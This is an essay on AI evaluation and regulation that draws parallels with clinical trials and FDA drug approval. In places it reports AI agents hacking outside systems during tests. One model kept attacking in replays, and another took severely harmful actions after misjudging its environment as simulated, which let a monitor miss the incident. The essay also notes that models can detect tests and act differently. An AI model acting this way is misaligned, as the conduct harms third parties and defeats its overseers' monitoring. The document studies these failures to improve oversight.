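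Repeating a run can also show how much of its result was luck. An internal research model at Anthropic stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, and in July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the run, the model usually kept attacking.

Evaluators can also switch parts of a system on and off to see which ones matter. Medical researchers did this with AAPHelp, a computer aid for diagnosis, in a randomized trial at eight hospitals. They found that giving doctors a structured form for recording symptoms raised diagnostic accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and that such changes in working habits helped more than the computer's advice. Evaluators can similarly test a model with and without each of its tools, and they don't need to recruit patients, at least when they are testing the model on its own.

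Models also leave much fuller records than patients do. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found no other case as serious. But records only help if someone examines them properly. The earliest incident happened in January, but Anthropic found none of them until July. One of its newer automated monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it wrongly classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning.

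Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can use them to check its statements. In the Mythos 5 case, internal readings weakly suggested that the model was sometimes less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed. Such readings are surrogates, like blood test results, and researchers still have to show that the readings predict behavior. Outside evaluators usually can't take them because developers of the leading closed models don't give them the necessary access.

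Evaluators can recreate a past failure and test newer models on it, as Anthropic did with the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating that their environment was simulated, and this time they were right. Anthropic therefore can't tell how often they would do the same on the real internet.

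## Who can require AI evaluations, and who checks them?

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires companies to get a regulator's permission before releasing a general-purpose AI model. The EU can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses, while the US government mostly asks for cooperation. The case for either one licensing AI models as the FDA licenses drugs depends partly on whether the same method could work for AI.

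### Does AI meet the conditions for approval regulation?

Carpenter and Ezell used the FDA's experience to list what approval regulation needs. A regulator has to be able to define the product, identify the firms that make it, measure the risk with tests, see what testing and development is going on, and stop firms from evading the rules. In 2024 they thought AI might not yet meet these conditions but could later. By late 2026 it met some of them much better than others.

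The FDA regulates specific molecules, but lawmakers have no equally clear way to define a risky AI model. European and Californian laws rely partly on how much computing went into training a model. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations and California's is ten times higher, which suggests that such thresholds are arbitrary. Carpenter and Ezell also ask whether a new model almost identical to an approved one should count as a new product.

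A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused and harms nobody, but an unreleased AI model can be stolen or can do damage while its developer is testing it. One of the models that broke into outside systems in 2026 was an internal research model at Anthropic, so a veto over releases would not have stopped it. Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility of requiring approval earlier, for large training runs or for the data centers where they take place.

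The companies that train leading models are easier to identify, because training costs so much that few can do it. They can also afford staff to deal with a regulator. But thousands of other businesses build products on these models and choose their own safeguards, often without the private information they would need to test them well. If anyone can download a model, a regulator may not know who is using it.

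Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of good tests perhaps the most important obstacle. Drug researchers have standard measurements for most of the likely harms, but nobody has an equally well-established warning sign of an AI catastrophe. Evaluators can now measure some dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, fairly directly. They are much less able to measure what a model tends to do, because it may detect a test and behave differently. A regulator would therefore have stronger evidence for decisions based on abilities than for decisions based on tendencies.

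A company can't legally test a new drug on Americans without telling the FDA, and the hospitals taking part would know about it anyway. But an AI company can test a model on its own computers without any outsider finding out, so a regulator might see only some of the tests, or tests of the original model but not of a modified version.

Training in secret is harder, because the largest runs need huge data centers that regulators or cloud companies could notice. A developer could still move to a country with weaker rules. The history of drug regulation is somewhat reassuring, since European countries long had looser standards than the United States but eventually moved toward the American ones. However, a badly tested drug mostly harms people in the countries that allow it, whereas an AI model can attack computers anywhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think common international rules would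 matter much more for AI than for drugs.

### Should governments license AI models?

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, has proposed licensing under the slogan "safe before sale," as Carpenter (2024) notes in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. The AI Now Institute makes a broader case, pointing out that the FDA checks both that a drug is safe and that it works, while AI policy has concentrated on risk. A regulator can't decide whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefit. An error rate acceptable in a program that finds cancers doctors miss may be unacceptable in one that only saves them typing.

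But developers of general-purpose models rarely make claims specific enough to test. AI Now wants the rules to make developers explain what problem a system addresses and what benefits it offers.

AI Now also values the FDA as a source of information. Drug companies must give the agency large amounts of internal data, and its staff do their own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the companies'. Researchers used the FDA's files to expose the unpublished antidepressant trials.

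Libertarian critics reply that lawsuits, professional duties and self-regulation can control the harms from AI. Carpenter and Ezell accept that this may be right, but point out that medicine has both lawsuits and approval regulation, so an argument for lawsuits isn't an argument against approval regulation.

A more serious objection is that reviews could be too slow. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 at most 70 days after version 5.1, so a 90-day review of each version would have taken longer than the gap between them. Licensing could also protect the largest companies from competition. AI Now concedes that documentation makes development more expensive, and that startups may be more reluctant than big companies to reveal details of unfinished products.

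A regulator with veto power can still approve harmful products if it relies on poor tests. The FDA, for example, approved two heart-rhythm drugs that turned out to kill patients. Officially licensing an AI system based on a weak benchmark could similarly give people false confidence in it.

Carpenter and Ezell suggest learning first from lighter rules, such as registration and reporting, and leave open whether governments should license AI. American drug law developed this way, since the 1906 act let the government remove products from the market but not block new drugs from entering it. In his earlier draft, Carpenter also wrote that AI rules may be easier to reverse than those in other fields, which would make experiments less risky.

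They also acknowledge that the main weakness of this approach is that some harms might be impossible to recover from. The sulfanilamide poisonings killed about 100 people and led to a better law. Someone who thinks the first AI disaster could be far worse has good reason to want a veto before the tests are ready, while someone who expects smaller failures can wait until the tests are ready.

### What do the rules in force require?

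The table compares the main rules in late 2026 with the FDA's rules for new drugs.

| | Must companies test? | Can the government stop a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Not in advance, but it can restrict a model afterwards |
| US federal government, general-purpose models | No | No |
| California, largest developers | They must publish a testing plan and follow it | No |
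| FDA, new drugs | Yes | Yes |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk," broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them with up-to-date methods. The evaluations must include adversarial testing, which developers must document. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking them until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

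The Commission can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also have independent experts evaluate a model and look at its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can fine a company €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €40 billion could have to pay €1.2 billion. The Next Web reports that refusing to provide information is enough for a fine.

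These are strong powers, but an AI company can release its model without waiting for the Commission, whereas a drug company has to show the FDA that its product works before selling it. Unclear evidence is therefore enough to keep a drug off the market, but not an AI model.

The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their AI agents had hacked outside systems during tests. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU can regulate the models that companies sell but not the tests in which the hacking occurred.

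In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of AI models. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model." Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners.

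Trump had planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The earlier version allowed up to 90 days for the review (Michigan Public, 2026, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*). The cut to 30 days limits what the government can learn, because benchmarks can be run in that time but Active Site's trial with laboratory beginners needed eight weeks. The benchmark is also classified, so outside researchers can't check whether it measures what officials think it does.

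The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, already tested models before release under voluntary agreements. The agreements cover biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The UK AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement with their developers. SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* quotes Diana Kelley of Noma Security, who warned that a voluntary process could "look reassuring without materially reducing risk." She wanted independent testing, clear risk thresholds and real consequences when a model fails.

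California has gone further than the federal government. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarize the results and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't specify which tests to run or what result is good enough, so it is closer to a reporting standard like CONSORT with fines attached than to the 1962 drug law. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

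These state laws may not last. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, though the proposal had not become law when CPO Magazine covered the June order.

California also sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The suit will test the critics' claim that liability can substitute for licensing. A court can act only after the harm, but a ruling on what OpenAI should have done could give other companies a reason to test more carefully.

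### How is the FDA approaching generative AI?

The FDA already has a veto over many medical devices, including software. According to MedTech Dive, it has authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. On August 18, 2026, the agency published a discussion paper on how it might assess such devices.

Under this approach, device makers would have to evaluate the finished device for its intended use, and the FDA would not assess the general-purpose model inside it. This avoids much of the difficulty of defining the product, since a program that drafts chest X-ray reports is far easier to test than a general-purpose model. The difficulty returns when the underlying model's developer updates it. The FDA asked how device makers could detect and respond to such changes.

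It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device makers to cite in their applications. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive compared this to the way a gel capsule maker can give the FDA its recipe without revealing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules. But a developer that earns little from medical devices may not bother to file anything.

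A generative device can receive and produce too many different messages for anyone to test them all. The FDA therefore looked to how society decides whether to trust doctors, who pass exams, practice under supervision and face periodic checks. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the two parts of the proposed competence test. Benchmarks would measure the device's clinical knowledge, analysis and safety. "Clinical confirmation" would then show how it performs in more realistic conditions. For example, a company could run the device on real patients' data without letting anyone act on its answers, have it talk to people playing patients, or carry out a study that follows real patients.

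Exams are a weaker test of chatbots than of doctors. A person who can answer the questions can usually also hold a conversation with a patient, which is part of why an exam is a reasonable test of a doctor. But in the British study of medical chatbots, the models' exam scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help. Clinical confirmation is therefore the more important half of the test, though some ways of doing it are much weaker than others. Running a device silently can show whether its answers match a doctor's, but not whether patients would understand and follow them.

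The FDA proposed a grid that rates a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A program that gives a doctor background information would be at one end, and one that changes a patient's drugs by itself would be at the other. The FDA has not said which devices would need which kind of evidence, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency's paper doesn't specify how much testing each part of the grid calls for. Lenz adds that the agency's paper doesn't explain how companies should set a pass mark when a device's answers vary.

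The agency also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz writes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it. Drug companies often finish their promised follow-up studies late, which is a reason for caution. Software should be easier to monitor because it can record everything it does. But records of a device's answers don't show what would have happened to the patients without the device.

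The FDA already makes a similar trade in a pilot program called TEMPO. It can let selected companies offer digital devices without the usual authorization to patients in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans, while the companies collect data on the results. By August 21 it had chosen four of about 40 planned companies, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *4 companies sign on to FDA's digital device pilot*. Two of the four use generative AI. Cadence's software helps clinicians adjust blood pressure drugs. Limbic's AI agent holds 20-minute therapy sessions by phone with people who have depression or anxiety, and clinicians oversee it.

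Without a control group, data from Limbic's patients can't show whether the agent helped them. Better evidence comes from a randomized, double-blind evaluation of Limbic's therapy agents, which the consultancy Innolitics says the company published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026. Innolitics also says the public record doesn't show exactly what evidence the FDA reviewed.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports a risk grid but warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber represents device makers and AI developers, who would bear the costs. In an earlier round of comments on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting after devices are sold, while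 device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, MedTech Dive reports. Some lawyers also doubt that the agency has authority over devices that could do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explicitly leaves open whether the agency would need new powers.

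Regulating by intended use also leaves out general chatbots. Many people ask them about their health, but the FDA doesn't review them because they aren't sold as medical devices. The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that until the rules are clearer, many companies are staying with administrative tools and other products that don't need review, because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." They may wait a long time, since the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and Covington notes that the main guidance came years later.

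### Who checks the evaluators?

A government that requires tests still has to decide who runs them. In banking, the examiners work for the government. Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of figures on each bank every quarter. AI developers face no comparable oversight, and outside evaluators usually see only what a company agrees to show them.

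An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to avoid upsetting it, because the developer can hire someone else next time. METR has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to their models. Refusing payment removes that pressure, but a company can still withhold access from an evaluator it dislikes. Government testers who work under voluntary agreements have the same problem. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can demand access.

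Drug regulation suggests a partial solution for private evaluators. Companies pay the FDA a fee for each application whatever the agency decides, and they can't take the application to a more lenient regulator. AI developers could similarly pay into a common fund, from which a public body would choose and pay the evaluators. No company could then pick its own evaluator, though the industry might still gain influence over the fund as a whole, as the FDA's fee negotiations show.

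Carpenter and Ezell note that testers with more access to a model can search more thoroughly for its worst behavior than testers who can only send it messages. Testers also need to know which tests the company ran itself, and they often depend on its employees to tell them.

AI Now points out that doctors, insurers and whistleblowers often notice problems that the FDA missed. Doctors also have a professional duty to their patients, while AI researchers have no equivalent duty that could protect them when they go against their employer's wishes.

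A dispute at OpenAI shows why this matters. On October 9, 2026, the company announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

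The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

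The public accounts are not enough to determine who is right. A company can have good reasons to control sensitive information, even when sharing it with an evaluator it has invited in. But whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an evaluator will learn less if employees think that speaking candidly to it could get them fired. California's law protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or managers who can act on them, but it does not list private evaluators such as METR.

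## Does the history of trials predict how AI evaluation will develop?

No regulator has to approve a general-purpose AI model before its release. American drugs were in the same position until 1938, which makes it tempting to forecast the future of AI testing from the history of medicine. The forecast depends on three premises:

1. Medicine knew how to make fair comparisons long before it routinely made them. Poor incentives, professional pride and missing institutions caused most of the delay.
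2. AI evaluation faces the same obstacles.
3. Fields that face the same obstacles develop in similar ways.

If all three are true, AI evaluation will mature slowly and unevenly, and some of its progress will come only after AI has done serious harm.

### Did medicine lack ideas?

The idea of a fair comparison is old. Chalmers, Dukan and colleagues (2012), in *The advent of fair treatment allocation schedules*, cite a 1648 proposal by the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont. He wanted to cast lots to decide which patients other doctors would bleed and purge and which he would treat in his own way.

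In 1816 Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, an army surgeon, reported that he and two colleagues had taken turns admitting 366 sick soldiers, so each surgeon treated a third. The two surgeons who never bled their patients lost six men between them (about 2%), while the third, who used bloodletting, lost 35 (29%). Yet bloodletting was still a standard treatment for pneumonia in Paris in the 1830s.

Chalmers, Dukan and colleagues found 240 reports from before 1948 of trials that used alternation or a similar method, 26 of them from before 1900. They can't say what share of all treatment studies this was, but doctors in many countries knew the method. Most had little reason to use it, since companies could sell a new treatment without testing it. Bothwell and Podolsky (2016), in *The Emergence of the Randomized, Controlled Trial*, attribute the trial to social as well as intellectual forces, and describe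 how it became a way of "taming the therapeutic marketplace."

*The problematic history of randomised controlled trials* (Matthews, 2025) gives the best reason to doubt the first premise. Matthews, the mathematician who thinks Hill never fully understood Fisher, blames the long use of alternation on a "quasirandomness fallacy," the belief that patients already arrive in a random enough order. Honest researchers with nothing to gain made this mistake for decades, and better incentives would not have corrected it. A historian quoted by the James Lind Library also argued that trials based on probability could not begin until there was a profession of trained statisticians.

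The premise is therefore stronger for controlled comparisons than for randomization, which many doctors misunderstood into the 1950s. But ignorance is a poor explanation for the flaws in later trials. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* puts the risk of bias from poor allocation concealment at 63% for trials published from 1990 to 1995, and still at 51% for those from 2010 to 2018, by which time textbooks had recommended concealment for more than half a century.

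### Does AI evaluation face the same obstacles?

The incentives in AI evaluation are similar to those in clinical trials. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes how investors fund models with high benchmark scores, which rewards developers for raising scores whether or not users benefit. In 2025, a group of outside evaluators sought to limit conflicts of interest by proposing minimum conditions for independent work, including rules on access to models and on pay that depends on the result.

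Dave and colleagues also built a simulated market in which language models played developers, investors and a regulator over 40 rounds. They tested the popular reform of keeping a benchmark's questions and their weighting secret. This brought scores closer to customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few. That could happen if, for example, the secret part gave extra credit for coding when customers mainly needed clear writing. Dave and colleagues offer the simulation only as a source of hypotheses, but it is a reason to test reforms before relying on them.

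Pride is a smaller obstacle to evaluation in AI than it was in medicine. Trials threatened doctors' authority, but AI researchers have long competed on shared tests, and a good score helps sell a model. AI therefore has plenty of tests, many of them weak, while medicine had too few.

AI evaluation also lacks reliable measures of some important properties, whereas the MRC's researchers in 1948 could already tell whether a patient had died. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) finds that measurements of AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision, and often fail to capture abstract properties such as deception. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the measurement of AI "nascent" compared with measurement in physics and psychology. Nobody has a reliable way to test the tendencies of a model that can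 detect when it is being tested. These unsolved problems will cause some of the delay, and new laws can't quickly remove them.

### When did each step happen?

The table gives approximate dates for the eight steps. The legal dates are for American law. The AI column lists early examples, and older ones may exist.

| Step | First use in medicine | Routine use in medicine | Legal requirement in medicine | Early counterpart in AI |
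|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair comparison | 1747 (Lind) | 1960s | 1962 | By 2009 (shared sets of test images) |
| Protection against bias | 1835 (Nuremberg) | Still incomplete | 1970 | 2023 (anonymous voting on Chatbot Arena) |
| Outcomes that matter | 1747 (recovery from scurvy) | Still incomplete | 1992, for some drugs approved on a surrogate | 2025 (METR's trial with programmers) |
| Ranking of evidence | 1979 (Canadian scale) | By 2008 (GRADE) | 1970, for drug approval only | None in general use |
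| Full reporting | 1996 (CONSORT) | Still incomplete | 2007 (summary results) | 2018 (model cards, short fact sheets about a model) |
| Registration | 2000 (ClinicalTrials.gov) | After 2005 | 2007 | By 2025 (individual trials) |
| Independent checking | 1905 (the American Medical Association's drug council) | 1938 | 1938 | By 2023 (ARC Evals, now METR) |
| Required tests | 1938 (safety) | 1970s | 1962 (effectiveness) | 2025 (EU) |

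Medicine did not take these steps in a fixed order. American law required controlled studies in 1962, long before medicine had a reporting standard or a large public registry. The same is happening in AI, where the EU requires evaluations even though the field has no agreed way to rank them.

Medicine adopted later reforms much faster. Fair comparison became a legal requirement 215 years after Lind's experiment, but trial registration became one seven years after ClinicalTrials.gov launched. By then medicine had a strong regulator and journals that could refuse to publish unregistered trials. AI evaluation began with some institutions in place, so medicine's recent history is probably a better guide to how fast it will develop than the two centuries before 1948.

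Even a rule that is adopted quickly may be slow to change practice. Only 47% of the trials published from 2010 to 2018 mentioned a registration number, and about 20% mentioned CONSORT.

### Reasons to expect faster or slower progress

AI evaluators can copy methods that medicine took decades to work out. The CONSORT reporting guidelines appeared 48 years after the streptomycin trial, while *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* appeared the year after METR's first trial with programmers. Claude suggested possible principles for the paper, and the researchers selected and revised them.

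AI can also do much of the routine work, such as searching millions of transcripts for signs of trouble. Tests are cheap to repeat, at least when they involve no people. Evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute already have money and staff, whereas the American Medical Association's drug council could not afford to run its own clinical studies.

Other differences will slow AI evaluation down. Models change quickly, which is a problem even for medical researchers who test AI. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered trials and found that they often evaluate "moving targets" and that very few cover generative AI. A patent also protects a drug company's market while it runs trials, but an AI company that waits to test its model may lose customers to a rival, and no regulator can make all AI companies wait.

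AI evaluation also has no agreed outcome as clear as death is in clinical trials. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school math students. Those with ordinary access to GPT-4 did better in practice sessions but worse than the control group once they lost access. A researcher who measured only practice would have called the AI a success. A version designed for tutoring largely avoided the harm. Many studies don't include people. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a review of 84 papers found that 83% measured technical performance and only 30% included human-centered evaluation.

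Developers give up little by adopting better statistics and fuller reporting, so these could spread quickly. Registration and independent access can expose a bad result, and trials of real outcomes can delay a sale. Developers will probably adopt these three practices later, and mainly where someone can require them to.

### Will it take a disaster?

Weidinger and colleagues write that other fields developed strong testing in response to crises. In the United States, rising road deaths helped campaigners such as Ralph Nader win a federal car safety law in 1966. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that AI could avoid this pattern, because setting standards before a large failure is cheaper than setting them afterwards. It says failures such as thalidomide led to the modern requirement that trials be preregistered and large enough. That makes medicine's response look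 quicker than it was, since American law did not require registration until 45 years after thalidomide.

Rules passed after a disaster also tend to address that particular kind of disaster. After the sulfanilamide poisonings, Congress required drugs to be tested for safety, but it did not require proof that they worked until 24 years later. The AI break-ins of 2026 could similarly lead to strict rules for cybersecurity tests while leaving tests of persuasion or medical advice unchanged.

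### Are there better models than the clinical trial?

An essay by Apollo Research used aviation as its historical example. The United States passed a law on air commerce in 1926, and countries set up an international aviation body in 1944, but by Apollo's account statistics did not support the safety standards until after about 1960. In online comments on the essay, one reader objected that engineers can describe a plane's operating conditions with a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and speed, while the situations an AI model encounters vary in far more ways. Another pointed out that aircraft testers want to show that a plane can do something, while AI testers often want to show that a model can't.

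The first reader also objected more broadly that a field's standards depend on what its researchers know, so AI evaluators who imitate the practices of mature fields may neglect the real scientific task of predicting what a model will do. Apollo replied that it too wanted research to come first and then inform standards.

Medicine's history partly supports the view that test methods have to come before requirements, since researchers knew how to run controlled trials before Congress required them. But the law then made companies pay for many more trials. Standards for AI evaluation could similarly increase demand for knowledge about how to test, though they can't replace that knowledge, and a law written too early could create demand for a bad test.

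Bank stress tests are another possible precedent, despite their failure before the 2008 crisis. The US Federal Reserve now makes up a financial crisis every year, and large banks that would lose too much in it must hold more capital. A government could write secret scenarios for AI, run them on each new version and require stronger safeguards for models that do badly. Repeated testing suits a changing product better than a one-time approval, and the company can't choose its own test. But regulators know much more about how banks lose money than about how AI models fail.

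Psychological testing has the advantage that it was designed to measure things that can't be observed directly. A psychologist would compare a test of a model's honesty with other tests, but would also check whether it covers all the important kinds of dishonesty or only those that are easy to score, and whether its scores predict lying in real use.

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes building a discipline on such methods, but acknowledges that human testing took decades to become credible and that AI agents change much faster than people do. *AI Psychometrics* (2026) also reports doubts about whether tests written for humans are valid for language models. For example, a person who says they enjoy parties probably goes to some, but a language model can't attend parties, so it is unclear what the same answer measures.

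Mukundan and colleagues propose a written argument called a Validity Case. An institution that relies on an AI system would have to state exactly what it claims, give its evidence and say where the claim stops applying. For instance, an employer whose system predicts how long applicants will stay in a job could not treat a low score as proof of laziness without separate evidence. If the evidence fell short, the employer would have to narrow the claim, find more evidence, stop using the system for that purpose or reconsider the decisions it had already made.

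A trial can be part of such a case, but only as evidence about what it measured. A trial showing that AI summaries save doctors time doesn't show that the summaries are accurate. In one evaluation of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits, 42% contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant.

A Validity Case also needs to state how strong each piece of evidence is, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows how to calculate this for safety tests. Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that its model gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 or to one in 2,000. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the probability of the worse rate falls only from 50% to 44%. If the two possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, the same result would lower that probability to 7%.

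The main weakness of a written case is that the institution writing it wants a particular answer, and a long document can be persuasive without being right. Mukundan and colleagues therefore call for independent review. Their model is the easiest of these to combine with the others, because a written case can use evidence from trials, stress tests or psychological tests.

### What happened in other fields?

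The third premise, that similar obstacles lead to similar histories, is the hardest to defend with one example. Medicine is a tempting example partly because trials became standard there, and hindsight makes that outcome look inevitable. *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health* calls postwar hardship a dominant reason that the streptomycin trial was possible. If there had been enough streptomycin for everyone, Hill might have waited years for another chance to run such a trial.

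Psychology and criminology used randomization earlier than medicine did, but neither field acquired a regulator like the FDA. *A Brief History of Evidence* mentions an 1884 psychology experiment that randomized the order in which people judged weights. *Between medicine and criminology* describes a youth study designed by the physician Richard Cabot in the late 1930s, now recognized as the first randomized trial in criminology.

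According to *Experimentation and social interventions*, experts considered randomized experiments the best way to evaluate American public programs from the early 1960s to the early 1980s. The experiments then lost favor because policy makers disliked the results, which often showed that the programs had almost no effect. An AI company could abandon evaluations for the same reason, whereas a drug company needs trials to sell new drugs.

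Development economics, unlike medicine, adopted trials without a regulator that could block an untested program. One of the field's first experiments, in 1974, tested math lessons taught by radio in primary schools. Thirty years later, experts were still meeting to ask why rigorous evaluations of aid programs were so rare. Trials then spread quickly as research groups such as J-PAL ran hundreds of them and large funders, including the Gates Foundation, paid for more.

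Not every science ends up relying on randomized trials. *Randomization Does Not Help Much, Comparability Does* points out that physicists who doubt a result repeat the experiment instead of randomizing. AI evaluators can often do the same when no people are involved. Paneth, Joyner and Casadevall (2022) complain in *The fossilization of randomized clinical trials* that trials became so dominant in medicine that some people treat all other evidence as unusable. AI evaluators who adopt randomized trials could make the same mistake.

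These histories suggest that trials last where the people who control money or permission want the results, but they don't support a general rule that rigor arrives slowly and after a disaster. For AI, the people with that control could be regulators, insurers, or large customers who refuse to buy untested models. The pessimistic forecast would look wrong if leading developers began publicly registering their final safety tests before a law or a disaster forced them to.
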